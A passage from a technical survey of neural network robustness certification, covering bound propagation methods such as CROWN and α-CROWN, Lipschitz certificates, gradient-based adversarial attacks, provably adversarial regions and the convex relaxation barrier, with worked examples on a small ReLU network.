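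Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, describes all three combinations with one algorithm. A number assigned to each layer sets how many layers the backward pass unrolls from there, and zero means that only intervals are used. The algorithm keeps the tighter of the old and new limits after each pass, so another pass can never loosen them. This matters even in the example, where the backward pass with Wong and Kolter's choice of α puts the third unit's lower limit at −1.45 for radius 0.45, while intervals give the tighter limit of −1.

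Most of the computation goes into finding these limits. Wong and Kolter's method needs a forward pass for every coordinate of the input, plus one for every unstable unit, starting at that unit's layer. They considered this completely infeasible for images the size of those in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and suggested random projections as one way to reduce the computation.

### CROWN and its slopes

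The upper and lower lines of an unstable unit do not have to be parallel. The early method Fast-Lin gave them equal slopes, which *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls the "parallel relaxation". *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses the lower slope α separately. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

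This small change made the certified radii 19 to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's on the larger ReLU networks that Zhang and colleagues report, but took roughly twice as long. For a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 units, the average max-norm radius rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169.

The method also extends to smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. If the function curves in one direction throughout the interval, a tangent bounds it on one side and the chord between its endpoints bounds it on the other. If the curvature changes direction within the interval, a line through one endpoint that is tangent to the curve elsewhere can replace the chord.

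A further improvement is to bound the difference between two scores directly. Subtracting separate bounds on each score pairs the nominal label's lowest score with the rival's highest, which may occur at different inputs.

The rule for α minimises the area for each unit separately, which is not always best for the final bound. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) makes this point about locally optimal relaxations. In the small network, α has no effect on the margin, which uses only upper lines, but it does affect a lower limit for the rival score, a₁ + a₂, whose true minimum is 0. With the same α for both units, the two lower lines add up to 2αx₁, which can fall to −2αε. Since u equals |l|, CROWN's rule picks α = 1 and the limit is −2ε. Choosing α = 0 gives the exact minimum, 0.

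The later method α-CROWN therefore treats every α as a variable and improves it by gradient ascent. These are the same free variables that Wong and Kolter had fixed. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, describe α-CROWN as three repeated steps:

1. Compute limits for the inputs of a layer's ReLUs from the bounds on earlier layers.
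2. Bound the ReLUs from below by a linear function with adjustable slopes.
3. Substitute the layer's weights and pass the resulting linear function back.

The second step is inexact because the box described by the limits contains combinations of ReLU inputs that the network never produces. If the ReLU inputs filled the box, some choice of slopes would make the step exact.

### From a yes or no to a radius

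For a fixed ε, these methods either prove the ball of radius ε robust or fail. A binary search over ε can turn these results into a certified radius. It keeps the largest ε that has passed and the smallest that has failed, and tests the midpoint.

A binary search for ε between 0 and 1, using the bound 1.5 − 3ε, starts at 0.5, where the test fails because the bound is exactly zero. The tests at 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and 0.46875 all succeed, so the certified radius after five tests is 0.46875. Each further test halves the remaining uncertainty.

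The two-unit network's bound is a simple formula in ε, so finding the radius takes no search. In a deep network, the limits on the hidden units change with ε, and so do the lines that depend on them. Zhang and colleagues therefore recompute every limit at each step of the binary search. Wong and Kolter used Newton's method, which estimates the next ε from the slope of the bound, and needed five or six steps per image. For an ordinarily trained MNIST classifier, the certified max-norm radius of correctly classified digits was only around 0.007.

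### Lipschitz certificates

A Lipschitz constant gives a radius without any search. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d changes its value by at most L × d. If L is a constant for the margin against every rival, the margin cannot reach zero before the input has moved by

m(x₀) / L.

For a linear classifier, the best L is the dual norm of the weights, which recovers the earlier formula. If the available constant is for the whole vector of scores, measured in the ℓ2 norm, the divisor is √2 × L, because the nominal score can fall while the rival's rises. Brau and colleagues stress that, once L is known, a certificate takes one forward pass of the network.

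The steepest piece of the margin in the two-unit example is 1.5 − 2x₁, so L = 2 in both the max norm and the ℓ2 norm. The certified radius of 1.5/2 = 0.75 is exact because the steepest piece extends from the centre to the nearest point of the boundary.

The three-unit version has the same robust region, but its margin at the centre is only 0.5. Its steepest slope is still 2, so the Lipschitz certificate shrinks to 0.25, smaller than the interval certificate. The margin stays flat until a₁ + a₂ exceeds 1, but the Lipschitz certificate doesn't account for this because it uses a single constant for the whole domain.

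Finding L is the harder problem. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a quick upper bound on L. For the two-unit network in the max norm, the constants are 2 for the first layer, 1 for ReLU and 2 for the output layer, so the product is 4 and the radius falls to 0.375. In the ℓ2 norm, the two linear layers each have constant √2, and the product is 2, the correct value of L.

The ℓ2 product loses nothing here because the first layer stretches every direction equally. In most trained networks, the layers stretch some directions far more than others, and the product is computed as if the most-stretched directions lined up from layer to layer. Brau and colleagues call the resulting estimate overly pessimistic. Semidefinite programs give more accurate constants, but *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025)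 notes that they scale poorly. The paper instead projects the constraints onto small random subspaces and tests this method on datasets up to ImageNet.

Chiu and colleagues compared the product bound with α-CROWN in the ℓ2 norm. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method certified as correctly classified at the stated radius, and the average time per image. The last column gives an upper limit on that percentage, computed with an attack.

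| Network and ℓ2 radius | Training keeps L small | Lipschitz product | α-CROWN | Upper limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | Yes | 29% (0.02 s) | 1.5% (1.38 s) | 50.5% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, 0.3 | Yes | 77% (1.00 s) | 0% (8.21 s) | 84% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.15 | No | 0% (0.40 s) | 3% (2.34 s) | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, 8/255 | No | 0% (0.36 s) | 5% (2.33 s) | 75.5% |

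The method that needs less compute is much better on networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant and useless on the others. α-CROWN does badly on all four networks because it uses boxes, which suit max-norm perturbations. The smallest box around an ℓ2 ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so most of the points in the box are outside the ball.

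### Scale in 2025 and 2026

In 2018, CROWN could certify a network with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. For m layers of n units each, its running time grows as m²n³. Chiu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that bound propagation, which includes interval propagation and CROWN, scales to networks with millions of units. General semidefinite relaxations still require too much computation beyond about 10,000 units.

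Much of the progress comes from graphics processors (GPUs), since the passes consist mostly of matrix multiplications. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, which combines these bounds with branching, can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU. The tool's bound-propagation library handles convolutional, residual and recurrent networks, according to Ladner and colleagues, and also transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

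Lipschitz certificates can be computed for the largest networks, but only for ones designed for the purpose. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built image classifiers with up to two billion parameters. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve ℓ2 lengths and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants stays at 1. On ImageNet, the largest model was correct and certified for 41.2% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A version trained for radius 1 reached 22.4% at that radius. Training the largest configuration required two machines with eight H100 GPUs each. Transformers are harder to certify this way because standard attention, which combines parts of the input, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

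GPU memory often limits bound propagation. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of sharing the work between two GPUs. One of them, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the coefficients of the backward pass. On a network with 4,096 inputs and a hidden layer of 262,144 units, it cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. To avoid constant communication between the GPUs, their version uses interval bounds inside the divided parts of the network. This hardly changed the bounds for a two-layer MNIST network, but it moved those for a six-layer one by up to 792. The bounds remained valid, but an error of that size would be much larger than any ordinary margin.

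Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights across GPUs and reassembles each matrix when a layer uses it. The bounds were identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide networks. The saving disappears when the α values take up most of the memory. For a residual network trained on CIFAR-100, α-CROWN proved the property without branching, but the α values took more than 4 gigabytes and the weights only about 95 megabytes. Dividing the weights slightly increased the peak memory on each GPU.

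## Outer bounds: adversarial examples and provably adversarial regions

A certificate gives a lower bound on the robustness radius r*, and the distance to any known adversarial input gives an upper bound. The hard part is finding an adversarial input whose distance is close to r*.

An adversarial input gives an upper bound on the radius in every norm, but the bound is tighter in some norms than in others. In the two-unit example, the boundary point (0.75, 0.75) is at max-norm distance 0.75, which equals the max-norm radius. Its ℓ1 distance is 1.5, twice the ℓ1 radius of 0.75, which is attained at the boundary point (0.75, 0). Researchers therefore usually design an attack for a particular norm.

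### Searching a ball of fixed radius

Most attacks that know the network's weights try to solve the attack problem directly, by looking for the smallest margin in a ball of radius ε. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). For a max-norm ball, it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin, or of a similar loss, at the current point.
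3. Move each coordinate by a small step in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. Clip any coordinate that has left the ball or the domain, and return to step 2.

*Perturbing the Phase* (2026) describes how the method developed. The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes a single step, the Basic Iterative Method repeats it, and PGD adds the random start. A later version, APGD, adjusts the step size during the run because, as *SDM* (2026) explains, a fixed step size is suboptimal.

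In the two-unit network with ε = 0.8, both units are on at the starting point (0.2, 0.1), and the gradient of the margin is (−2, 0). PGD therefore increases x₁ to 0.8, where the margin is −0.1. At the starting point (0.1, 0.4), only the first unit is on and the gradient is (−1, −1), so PGD increases both coordinates until it reaches (0.8, 0.8), where the margin is also −0.1. Either run proves that r* ≤ 0.8.

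### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The same attack fails if it starts at the nominal input. Both ReLU inputs are 0 there, and software usually sets the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves, whatever the radius. PGD also never moves if it starts where x₁ is below −|x₂|, because both units are off. This region is the left-hand quarter of every square around the centre, so a quarter of uniform random starts fail. All the others reach an adversarial input if ε is above 0.75.

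Restarts solve the problem here, since ten random starts all fail only about once in a million attempts. They help much less with the three-unit network from the previous section, whose margin is 0.5 − ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1). It has the same robust region and radius, but its gradient is zero wherever a₁ + a₂ is at most 1. That covers about 78% of the ball of radius 0.8, so ten random starts all fail about 8% of the time. An attack's chance of success therefore depends on how the network computes its scores, even when the labels are identical.

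Researchers call this gradient masking when it makes a trained network look more robust than it is. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found a clear case with a radius of 255/255. At that radius the ball contains every possible image, so the network's accuracy under attack should be 0%, but an iterative attack with momentum left one network with 16% accuracy.

Running an attack on two sets, one inside the other, can reveal less obvious failures. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran an ℓ1 version of APGD against ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. With a total change of at most 20, the attack succeeded on 63.50% of the images. When they also limited the change in each coordinate to 4/255, which can only remove inputs from the search, success rose to 67.25%. The wider search therefore missed adversarial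 examples for at least 3.75% of the images.

Adversarial examples can also be hidden on purpose. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained networks with planted counterexamples and kept only the counterexamples that a series of strong attacks had failed to find. Of its 26 networks, 22 contained at least seven hidden examples. These examples tended to lie very close to the decision boundary. The networks are artificial, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary training hides adversarial examples, but they show that a failed attack doesn't prove robustness as a certificate does.

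### Moving closer to the boundary

A successful attack often finds an adversarial example farther from the nominal input than necessary. Bisection shortens the distance using only the network's labels. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes the procedure, which keeps a point u with the nominal label and a point v with another label, tests a point between them, and replaces whichever of the two has the same label as the new point. When u and v are close enough, the procedure returns v, which is always adversarial.

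Bisection finds a boundary point on one line, but a boundary point in another direction may be nearer. In the two-unit example, (0.6, 1) is adversarial at max-norm distance 1. Bisecting the segment from the centre to this point gives a distance of about 0.94, still well above 0.75, and a tighter bound requires searching in a different direction.

Attacks that use only labels search over directions, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that standard bisection needs about 20 queries per direction for a precision of 0.001. The paper's variant uses fewer queries by testing two directions at the same distance and dropping one as soon as it fails. *GuidedRay* (2026) describes Ray Search, which starts with a direction whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, flips blocks of signs, and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer. In the example, the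 direction (−1, 1) never meets the boundary, but flipping the first sign gives (1, 1), which meets it at exactly 0.75.

If gradients are available, one can instead run PGD at several radii and search for the smallest ε at which it succeeds. This resembles the binary search for a certified radius, but each success gives an upper bound on r* rather than a lower bound. If PGD fails at ε = 0.7, that does not show that r* is above 0.7.

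Minimum-distance attacks avoid the repeated runs by changing the radius during a single search. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) adapts APGD into one such attack, called APGD_min. It chooses its initial radius by treating the network as a linear classifier and using a formula based on the dual norm of the gradient. At (0.1, 0) in the two-unit example, the margin is 1.3 and the dual norm is 2, so the estimated distance to the boundary is 1.3/2 = 0.65, which is correct. The attack shrinks the radius towards the shortest adversarial distance found so far after each successful step, and expands it after each failure. At set checkpoints it halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example.

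### Which attacks find the shortest distances

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, allowing each about 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For every image, it recorded the shortest distance any attack found. An attack that always matched this distance would score 100%, and none did. In the max norm, a version of APGD came closest, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. In the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, the best CIFAR-10 scores were around 93%.

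The implementation can matter more than the choice of attack. The original APGD code scored 90.9% in the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, while another library's version scored 26%. That library used five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the allowance before the attack could try smaller radii.

Because different attacks succeed on different images, Scionis and colleagues combined them. They used 17 robust networks to select attacks from a pool of seven, then tested the combinations on 13 other networks. With 12,000 passes per image, the combinations averaged 98.9% of the whole pool's performance in the ℓ1 norm and 99.6% in both the ℓ2 and max norms. They also compared the combinations with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks designed for a fixed radius. Over the full range of radii, the combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks in the ℓ1 norm,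 12 in the ℓ2 norm and 10 in the max norm. At the single max-norm radius where AutoAttack is normally used, it remained slightly stronger on average.

These scores measure distance from the best known attack, which may be far from r*. If every attack in the pool misses the same nearby example, the scores do not change. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it does not faithfully evaluate networks that mask their gradients.

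### Attack distances compared with exact ones

Measuring how far attacks are from the true radius requires knowing that radius. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, computed it for networks small enough for an exact solver. They used three architectures for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. They trained each architecture in three ways, for a total of 18 networks: normally, on adversarial examples generated by PGD, and on such examples with extra steps that reduce the number of unstable units.

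For about 2,250 test images per dataset, they ran seven attacks in the max norm and kept the nearest adversarial example that any attack found for each image. The attacks were PGD, the Basic Iterative Method, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the Brendel–Bethge attack and uniform random noise. They then ran MIPVerify, a solver that can find the nearest adversarial example exactly. The whole project took about 45,000 core-hours.

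The pool's distances were close to the exact ones. With settings that favoured accuracy over speed, they were on average 4.09% too large for MNIST and 2.21% too large for CIFAR-10. With faster settings, the average errors were 4.65% and 2.04%, and the run took about eight hours on one desktop computer. The error for individual networks ranged from 0.18% to 9.50%. With the slower settings, the error was below one brightness level (1/255) for about 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images.

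Single attacks did much worse, as the average overestimates with the slower settings show:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 508.7% |
| All seven together | 4.1% | 2.2% |

An attack that performs poorly on average can still improve the pool. Removing Brendel–Bethge raises the pool's error to 6.8% on MNIST and 2.5% on CIFAR-10. Removing both random noise and the Fast Gradient Sign Method doesn't change the error.

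The overestimate was also predictable. A straight line fitted to attack distances and exact distances explained more than 99% of the variation on average, so Marro and Lombardi suggest correcting the attack distance to estimate the true one. They fitted one correction so that the corrected distance would exceed the true distance in only 1% of cases. On held-out images, it exceeded the true distance in about 1% of cases for most networks, but in 4.1% for one CIFAR-10 network. The corrected distance is therefore a statistical estimate and can't replace a certificate or the uncorrected distance as a guaranteed bound.

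Errors of 2 to 5% may not carry over to large networks. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for architectures and training settings that balanced accuracy against the solver's ability to finish. The resulting networks have only one or two hidden layers, and none classified more than 56% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Even so, the solver did not reach a precise answer in 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases, and Marro and Lombardi excluded these from the averages. For one CIFAR-10 network, this removed 44% of the images. If attacks also do worse on the cases that are hard for the solver, the averages understate the attacks' error. Marro and Lombardi caution that the results might not hold for other data or defences. The planted examples in *SoundnessBench* show that the error can be much larger for networks built to defeat attacks.

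### From adversarial points to adversarial regions

To remove more than single points from the outer bound on the robust region, we must prove that every input in a set is adversarial. We can do this by applying the relaxations from the previous section to a rival label. If we prove that the rival label has the highest score throughout a box, the whole box is in the adversarial region.

Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed a method called PARADE that constructs such boxes. It begins by collecting thousands of adversarial examples with the same rival label and fitting a box around them. They call this the overapproximating box, though it may leave out adversarial inputs that the attacks missed. It usually contains harmless inputs as well. PARADE then shrinks it to an underapproximating box that contains only adversarial inputs, using this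 loop:

1. Run a certifier on the current box. It returns a linear function L(x) that is never larger than the rival's lead over the other labels.
2. If the minimum of L on the box is at least zero, stop and return the box.
3. Otherwise, write the minimum as −e and choose a tolerance p = c × e, where c is between 0 and 1.
4. Find the largest box inside the current one on which L is at least −p, and return to step 1.

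For changes in pixel brightness, "largest" means the greatest sum of side lengths, so step 4 is a linear program. Setting p to zero immediately would guarantee a proof but could remove more of the box than necessary. The certifier's bounds usually tighten as the box shrinks, so a box that misses the target under the old L may meet it under the new L. When p falls below a small threshold, PARADE sets it to zero to finish the search.

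In the two-unit example, the tightest box around all the adversarial inputs has x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The rival's lead is a₁ + a₂ − 1.5, and CROWN's lower lines give L(x) = 2x₁ − 1.5, whose minimum on this box is −0.5. With c = 0.5, the tolerance is 0.25 and the left edge moves to 0.625. The next round moves it to 0.6875, and it ends at 0.75 when p becomes zero. If we count ties as adversarial, the final box contains only adversarial inputs and covers 89% of the adversarial region, missing two small triangles at the region's left-hand corners. The box's distance from the centre is 0.75, the exact robustness radius.

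Dimitrov and colleagues compared PARADE with a simpler method that moves every side inwards by the same amount. In the example, this is wasteful because moving the left edge to 0.75 also moves the right edge to 0.75, which leaves a box with no width. In their experiments, they counted a region as a success if it contained more than 1,000 distinct images. The table gives the number of successes and the median number of images per region.

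| Network | Regions attempted | Equal shrinking | PARADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 53 | 41 (10²⁴) | 53 (10¹²¹) |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 32 | 31 (10³³⁹) | 32 (10⁴⁹⁴) |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 29 | 15 (10⁹) | 28 (10¹³⁷) |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 44 | 28 (10³⁶⁰) | 44 (10⁴⁸⁶) |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 36 | 26 (10³⁸⁰) | 36 (10⁵⁷³) |

The largest regions took about two minutes each. The counts are enormous, but the balls that contain the regions also hold enormous numbers of images. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the ball of radius 0.008 used for the last network allows up to five values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. That gives up to 10²¹⁴⁷ images, of which 10⁵⁷³ is a tiny fraction. An optional step cuts the overapproximating box with slanted planes instead, which produces a larger region that still contains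 the original box.

PARADE also handles rotation, scaling and other geometric changes, where a region is a range of values for three or four parameters. Dimitrov and colleagues used this setting to make a comparison with regions checked only by sampling. In 24 such regions for one MNIST network, an average of 95.5% of samples were adversarial. They then sampled a small part of each region, at the corner closest to the original image. In 14 of the 24 regions, fewer than half of the samples from that corner were adversarial, and in nine of those 14, none were.

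A certified region cannot contain such a harmless corner if the certifier is sound. But PARADE only works on networks its certifier can handle. The largest network in these experiments had about 62,000 units, and Dimitrov and colleagues could not apply the method to ImageNet classifiers. On two of the MNIST networks, the certifier's bounds on the initial box were so loose that the researchers had to shrink the box equally on all sides before the loop would converge.

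## Why relaxed certificates fall short, and how tighter relaxations help

On networks small enough to solve exactly, Marro and Lombardi's pool of attacks overestimated the robustness radius by only a few percent. Certificates from relaxations are often much further from the true value. Some of this shortfall comes from shortcuts that save computation, such as choosing the slopes of the backward pass by a rule, and more computation can remove that part. The rest would remain even if we solved every linear program exactly.

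### Three bounds with the same value

Salman and colleagues compare three lower bounds on p(ε), the smallest margin in the ball. All three use the same limits l and u on the input of each hidden unit.

- The relaxed problem replaces each activation function with the smallest convex set that contains its graph between l and u. For ReLU, this is the triangle.
- The dual of the relaxed problem has a multiplier for each of its constraints.
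- The dual of the original problem has a multiplier for each of the network's exact equations, as in Dvijotham and colleagues' method.

For ReLU networks, the third approach gives a bound no tighter than that of the triangle relaxation, even though it never replaces the ReLU with anything larger. Two theorems prove this and extend the result to other activation functions.

The relaxed problem and its dual have the same value if the functions that bound each activation from below and above have finite Lipschitz constants, as the triangle's straight sides do. Slater's condition, the usual route to strong duality, can fail here. For example, suppose that a unit's weights are all zero, its constant is −1, and a crude method has given it the limits −1 and 1. Its input can only be −1, where the triangle has no height, so no point satisfies the inequalities strictly. Salman and colleagues instead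 prove the equality by shifting every constraint by a small amount and showing that the minimum falls by at most a fixed multiple of the shift. The minimum is a convex function of the shifts, so a non-vertical plane touches its graph from below at zero shift. The plane's slopes give multipliers for which the dual equals the minimum.

The other theorem is that the duals of the relaxed and original problems have the same value if no two outputs of an activation layer depend on the same input to that layer. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers satisfy this condition, and so does max pooling if its windows don't overlap. For fixed multipliers, each unit contributes a separate term, the minimum of μz − λσ(z) over all z between l and u, where σ is the activation function. The expression μz − λσ(z) is a linear function of the point (z, σ(z)), and a linear function has the same minimum on a set as on the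 set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Replacing the graph of σ with its convex hull therefore leaves the term unchanged.

In the two-unit example, the best multipliers make this term z/2 − a, where a is the unit's output. On the graph of ReLU between z = −2ε and z = 2ε, the term is smallest at the two ends, where it equals −ε. It also equals −ε along the slanted side of the triangle, which joins those ends. The triangle contains many points that the unit never produces, but none of them makes the term smaller than −ε.

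Salman and colleagues call the common value, which is 1.5 − 3ε in the example, a convex relaxation barrier. It limits interval propagation, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's backward pass. The barrier depends on the limits l and u, so a method that tightens them can still improve the bound.

### The size of the gap in 2019

To measure the effect of the barrier, Salman and colleagues solved every linear program that the best relaxed bound requires. They estimated that, at ten seconds per program, one processor would need around 11 days to process ten images on a network of 10,000 units, so they split the work into about 100 million jobs and ran them on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

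The first comparison of radii used ten images from each dataset. For MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the distance found by PGD was 1.5 to 5 times the certified max-norm radius. This ratio was below 1.5 for networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound. On CIFAR-10 it was between 1.5 and 2 for every network. Networks with random weights had similar gaps, so training does not cause them. Ten images is a small sample, and the ratios also include any error in the attack.

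A second experiment bounded the robust error on the whole MNIST test set. The robust error is the share of images that the network misclassifies or that have an adversarial example in the ball. Attacks bound this share from below and certificates bound it from above, while an exact solver with a one-hour limit does both. The table shows results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units.

| Training | Radius | PGD, at least | Exact solver | Best relaxation, at most | Backward pass, at most |
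|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| On PGD examples | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On PGD examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on PGD examples at radius 0.1, the attack and the backward pass are 55.5 percentage points apart, and the other columns show why. Solving the linear programs exactly removes 9.8 points. At least 27.2 points come from the relaxation, because the exact solver proved that the robust error is no more than 34.37%. The attack missed at least 0.4 points. The remaining 18.1 points are images that the solver could not settle within an hour. Each of these is due to the relaxation if the image is robust, and to the attack if it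 is not.

### Where the looseness comes from

Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness, all of which appear in the small networks used so far.

First, the limits on a layer describe a box, which ignores how the inputs of its units depend on one another. In the two-unit example, the limits allow any pair (z₁, z₂) with both values between −2ε and 2ε. But z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, so the pairs that can occur satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2ε and fill a diamond with half the area of the box. The linear program keeps the equations for z₁ and z₂, but its triangles are set as if the whole box were possible.

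Errors in the limits also build up from layer to layer, as in the three-unit network. Salman and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem for very deep networks.

Finally, every unstable unit adds its own error because its triangle allows outputs that are too large. Branching removes this error by treating the two halves of the unit's range separately, but it creates more subproblems.

### Joint constraints on several units

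Describing the two units of the example together removes the looseness completely. For every input in the ball of radius ε,

a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + ε.

This holds because the sum of the two outputs is the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁. Both x₁ and x₂ lie between −ε and ε, so each of the four is at most x₁ + ε. Since x₁ is at most ε, the sum is at most 2ε and the margin is at least 1.5 − 2ε. This bound is the exact minimum, and it certifies every radius below 0.75. The same constraint also makes the three-unit network's bound exact, because it limits the third unit's input to at most 2ε − 1, which keeps its output below 0.5 whenever ε is below 0.75.

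Adding the two triangle constraints gives only a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 2ε. No relaxation of the units over the whole box could give the stronger constraint, because it fails at the corner where z₁ = z₂ = 2ε. There the outputs would add up to 4ε, while the right-hand side, (z₁ + z₂)/2 + ε, is only 3ε. The constraint is valid because this corner lies outside the diamond.

Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, describe a method that finds constraints of this kind automatically. For each layer it does the following:

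1. Choose overlapping groups of k units, usually with k between 3 and 5.
2. Bound the inputs of each group by limiting their sums and differences as well as the individual values. This takes 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities.
3. Cut the resulting shape wherever one of the inputs is zero, so that every ReLU is linear on each piece. Then compute a convex set that contains all the pieces together with their outputs.
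4. Add the inequalities that describe this set to the linear program.

For the example's two units, step 2 produces eight inequalities, which describe the diamond exactly. Step 3 cuts the diamond into four triangles whose corners are the centre and the four tips. The joint constraint is a linear inequality that holds at these five points, so it holds on the convex hull of the pieces, which is the exact hull.

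Computing a convex hull takes time that grows exponentially with the number of units, so a whole layer is too large to treat as a single group. An earlier method computed the hull of each small group exactly, which limited the size and number of groups. Müller and colleagues approximate the hull in polynomial time and can process up to a hundred times as many groups. They verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks, and up to 34% more on tanh networks. They also verified a driving network with more than 100,000 units in a few minutes.

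### A tighter relaxation of one unit

We can also close the gap in the example without a joint constraint. The triangle is the tightest convex set for a ReLU if we look only at z, the number that enters it. But z is a weighted sum of several inputs, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) uses those inputs directly to derive the smallest convex set that contains every combination of inputs and output when each input has its own lower and upper limit. This set keeps the two lower sides of the triangle and replaces the slanted upper side with several new inequalities.

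For the first unit of the example, the new inequalities are

a₁ ≤ x₁ + ε and a₁ ≤ x₂ + ε.

Averaging the first unit's inequalities, a₁ ≤ x₁ + ε and a₁ ≤ x₂ + ε, gives a₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε, which is the slanted side of the triangle. Together, the two inequalities are therefore at least as tight as that side everywhere. At the corner (ε, −ε), the unit's input is 0, and the triangle allows an output of ε, while the second inequality allows only 0. The second unit's inequalities are a₂ ≤ x₁ + ε and a₂ ≤ ε − x₂. Adding a₁ ≤ x₂ + ε and a₂ ≤ ε − x₂ gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2ε, which again produces the exact radius of 0.75, even though each of the two inequalities involves only one unit.

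The new relaxation's advantage over the triangle can grow with the number of inputs. If a unit adds up n inputs, each between −1 and 1, the sum is 0 at any corner of the input box where half of the inputs are 1 and half are −1, so the true output is also 0. The triangle allows outputs up to n/2 there, but the new relaxation is exact at every corner of the box.

In general, each upper inequality comes from a set I of inputs and one further input h. Let Lᵢ be the end of input i's range that makes z smaller, and Uᵢ the end that makes it larger. Let ℓ(I) be the value of z when the inputs in I are at L and all the others are at U. If ℓ(I) is at least zero but becomes negative when h joins I, then

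a ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I)·(x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. A unit with 10 inputs can have up to 1,260 such inequalities, and one with 20 inputs can have more than 1.8 million.

A solver does not need the full list. In a cutting-plane method, it starts with the triangles, finds the best solution, and checks whether that solution violates any of the missing inequalities. If so, it adds the most violated one and solves the program again. To find that inequality, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues sort the inputs by how far each has moved from L towards U, then add them to I in that order until ℓ(I) would become negative. They also give a version that runs in time proportional to the number of inputs.

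The same inequalities work in a backward pass, where they replace the triangle's upper line when they give a better bound. In Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' experiments, this fast method verified more than the best possible linear program with triangles. The convex relaxation barrier still holds, but only for relaxations that represent all of a ReLU's inputs by the single number z. The new relaxation is also limited, because it assumes that a unit's inputs fill a box, while in later layers those inputs are the outputs of other units and usually depend on one another.

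### Semidefinite relaxations

Products of variables can also capture how units depend on one another. The equation a = ReLU(z) is equivalent to the three conditions a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. The last condition means that a equals either 0 or z, and the inequalities ensure that it is the larger of the two. In this form, the whole attack problem has only linear and quadratic constraints.

The number 1, the inputs and all the hidden outputs can be collected in a vector v. The matrix M = vvᵀ then contains the product of every pair of entries, so the quadratic constraints on v are linear constraints on M. Any such matrix is positive semidefinite, which means it has no negative eigenvalues, and has rank one. Only the first property is convex. Keeping it and dropping the rank constraint turns the attack problem into a semidefinite program, a relaxation that Salman and colleagues credit to Raghunathan,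 Steinhardt and Liang.

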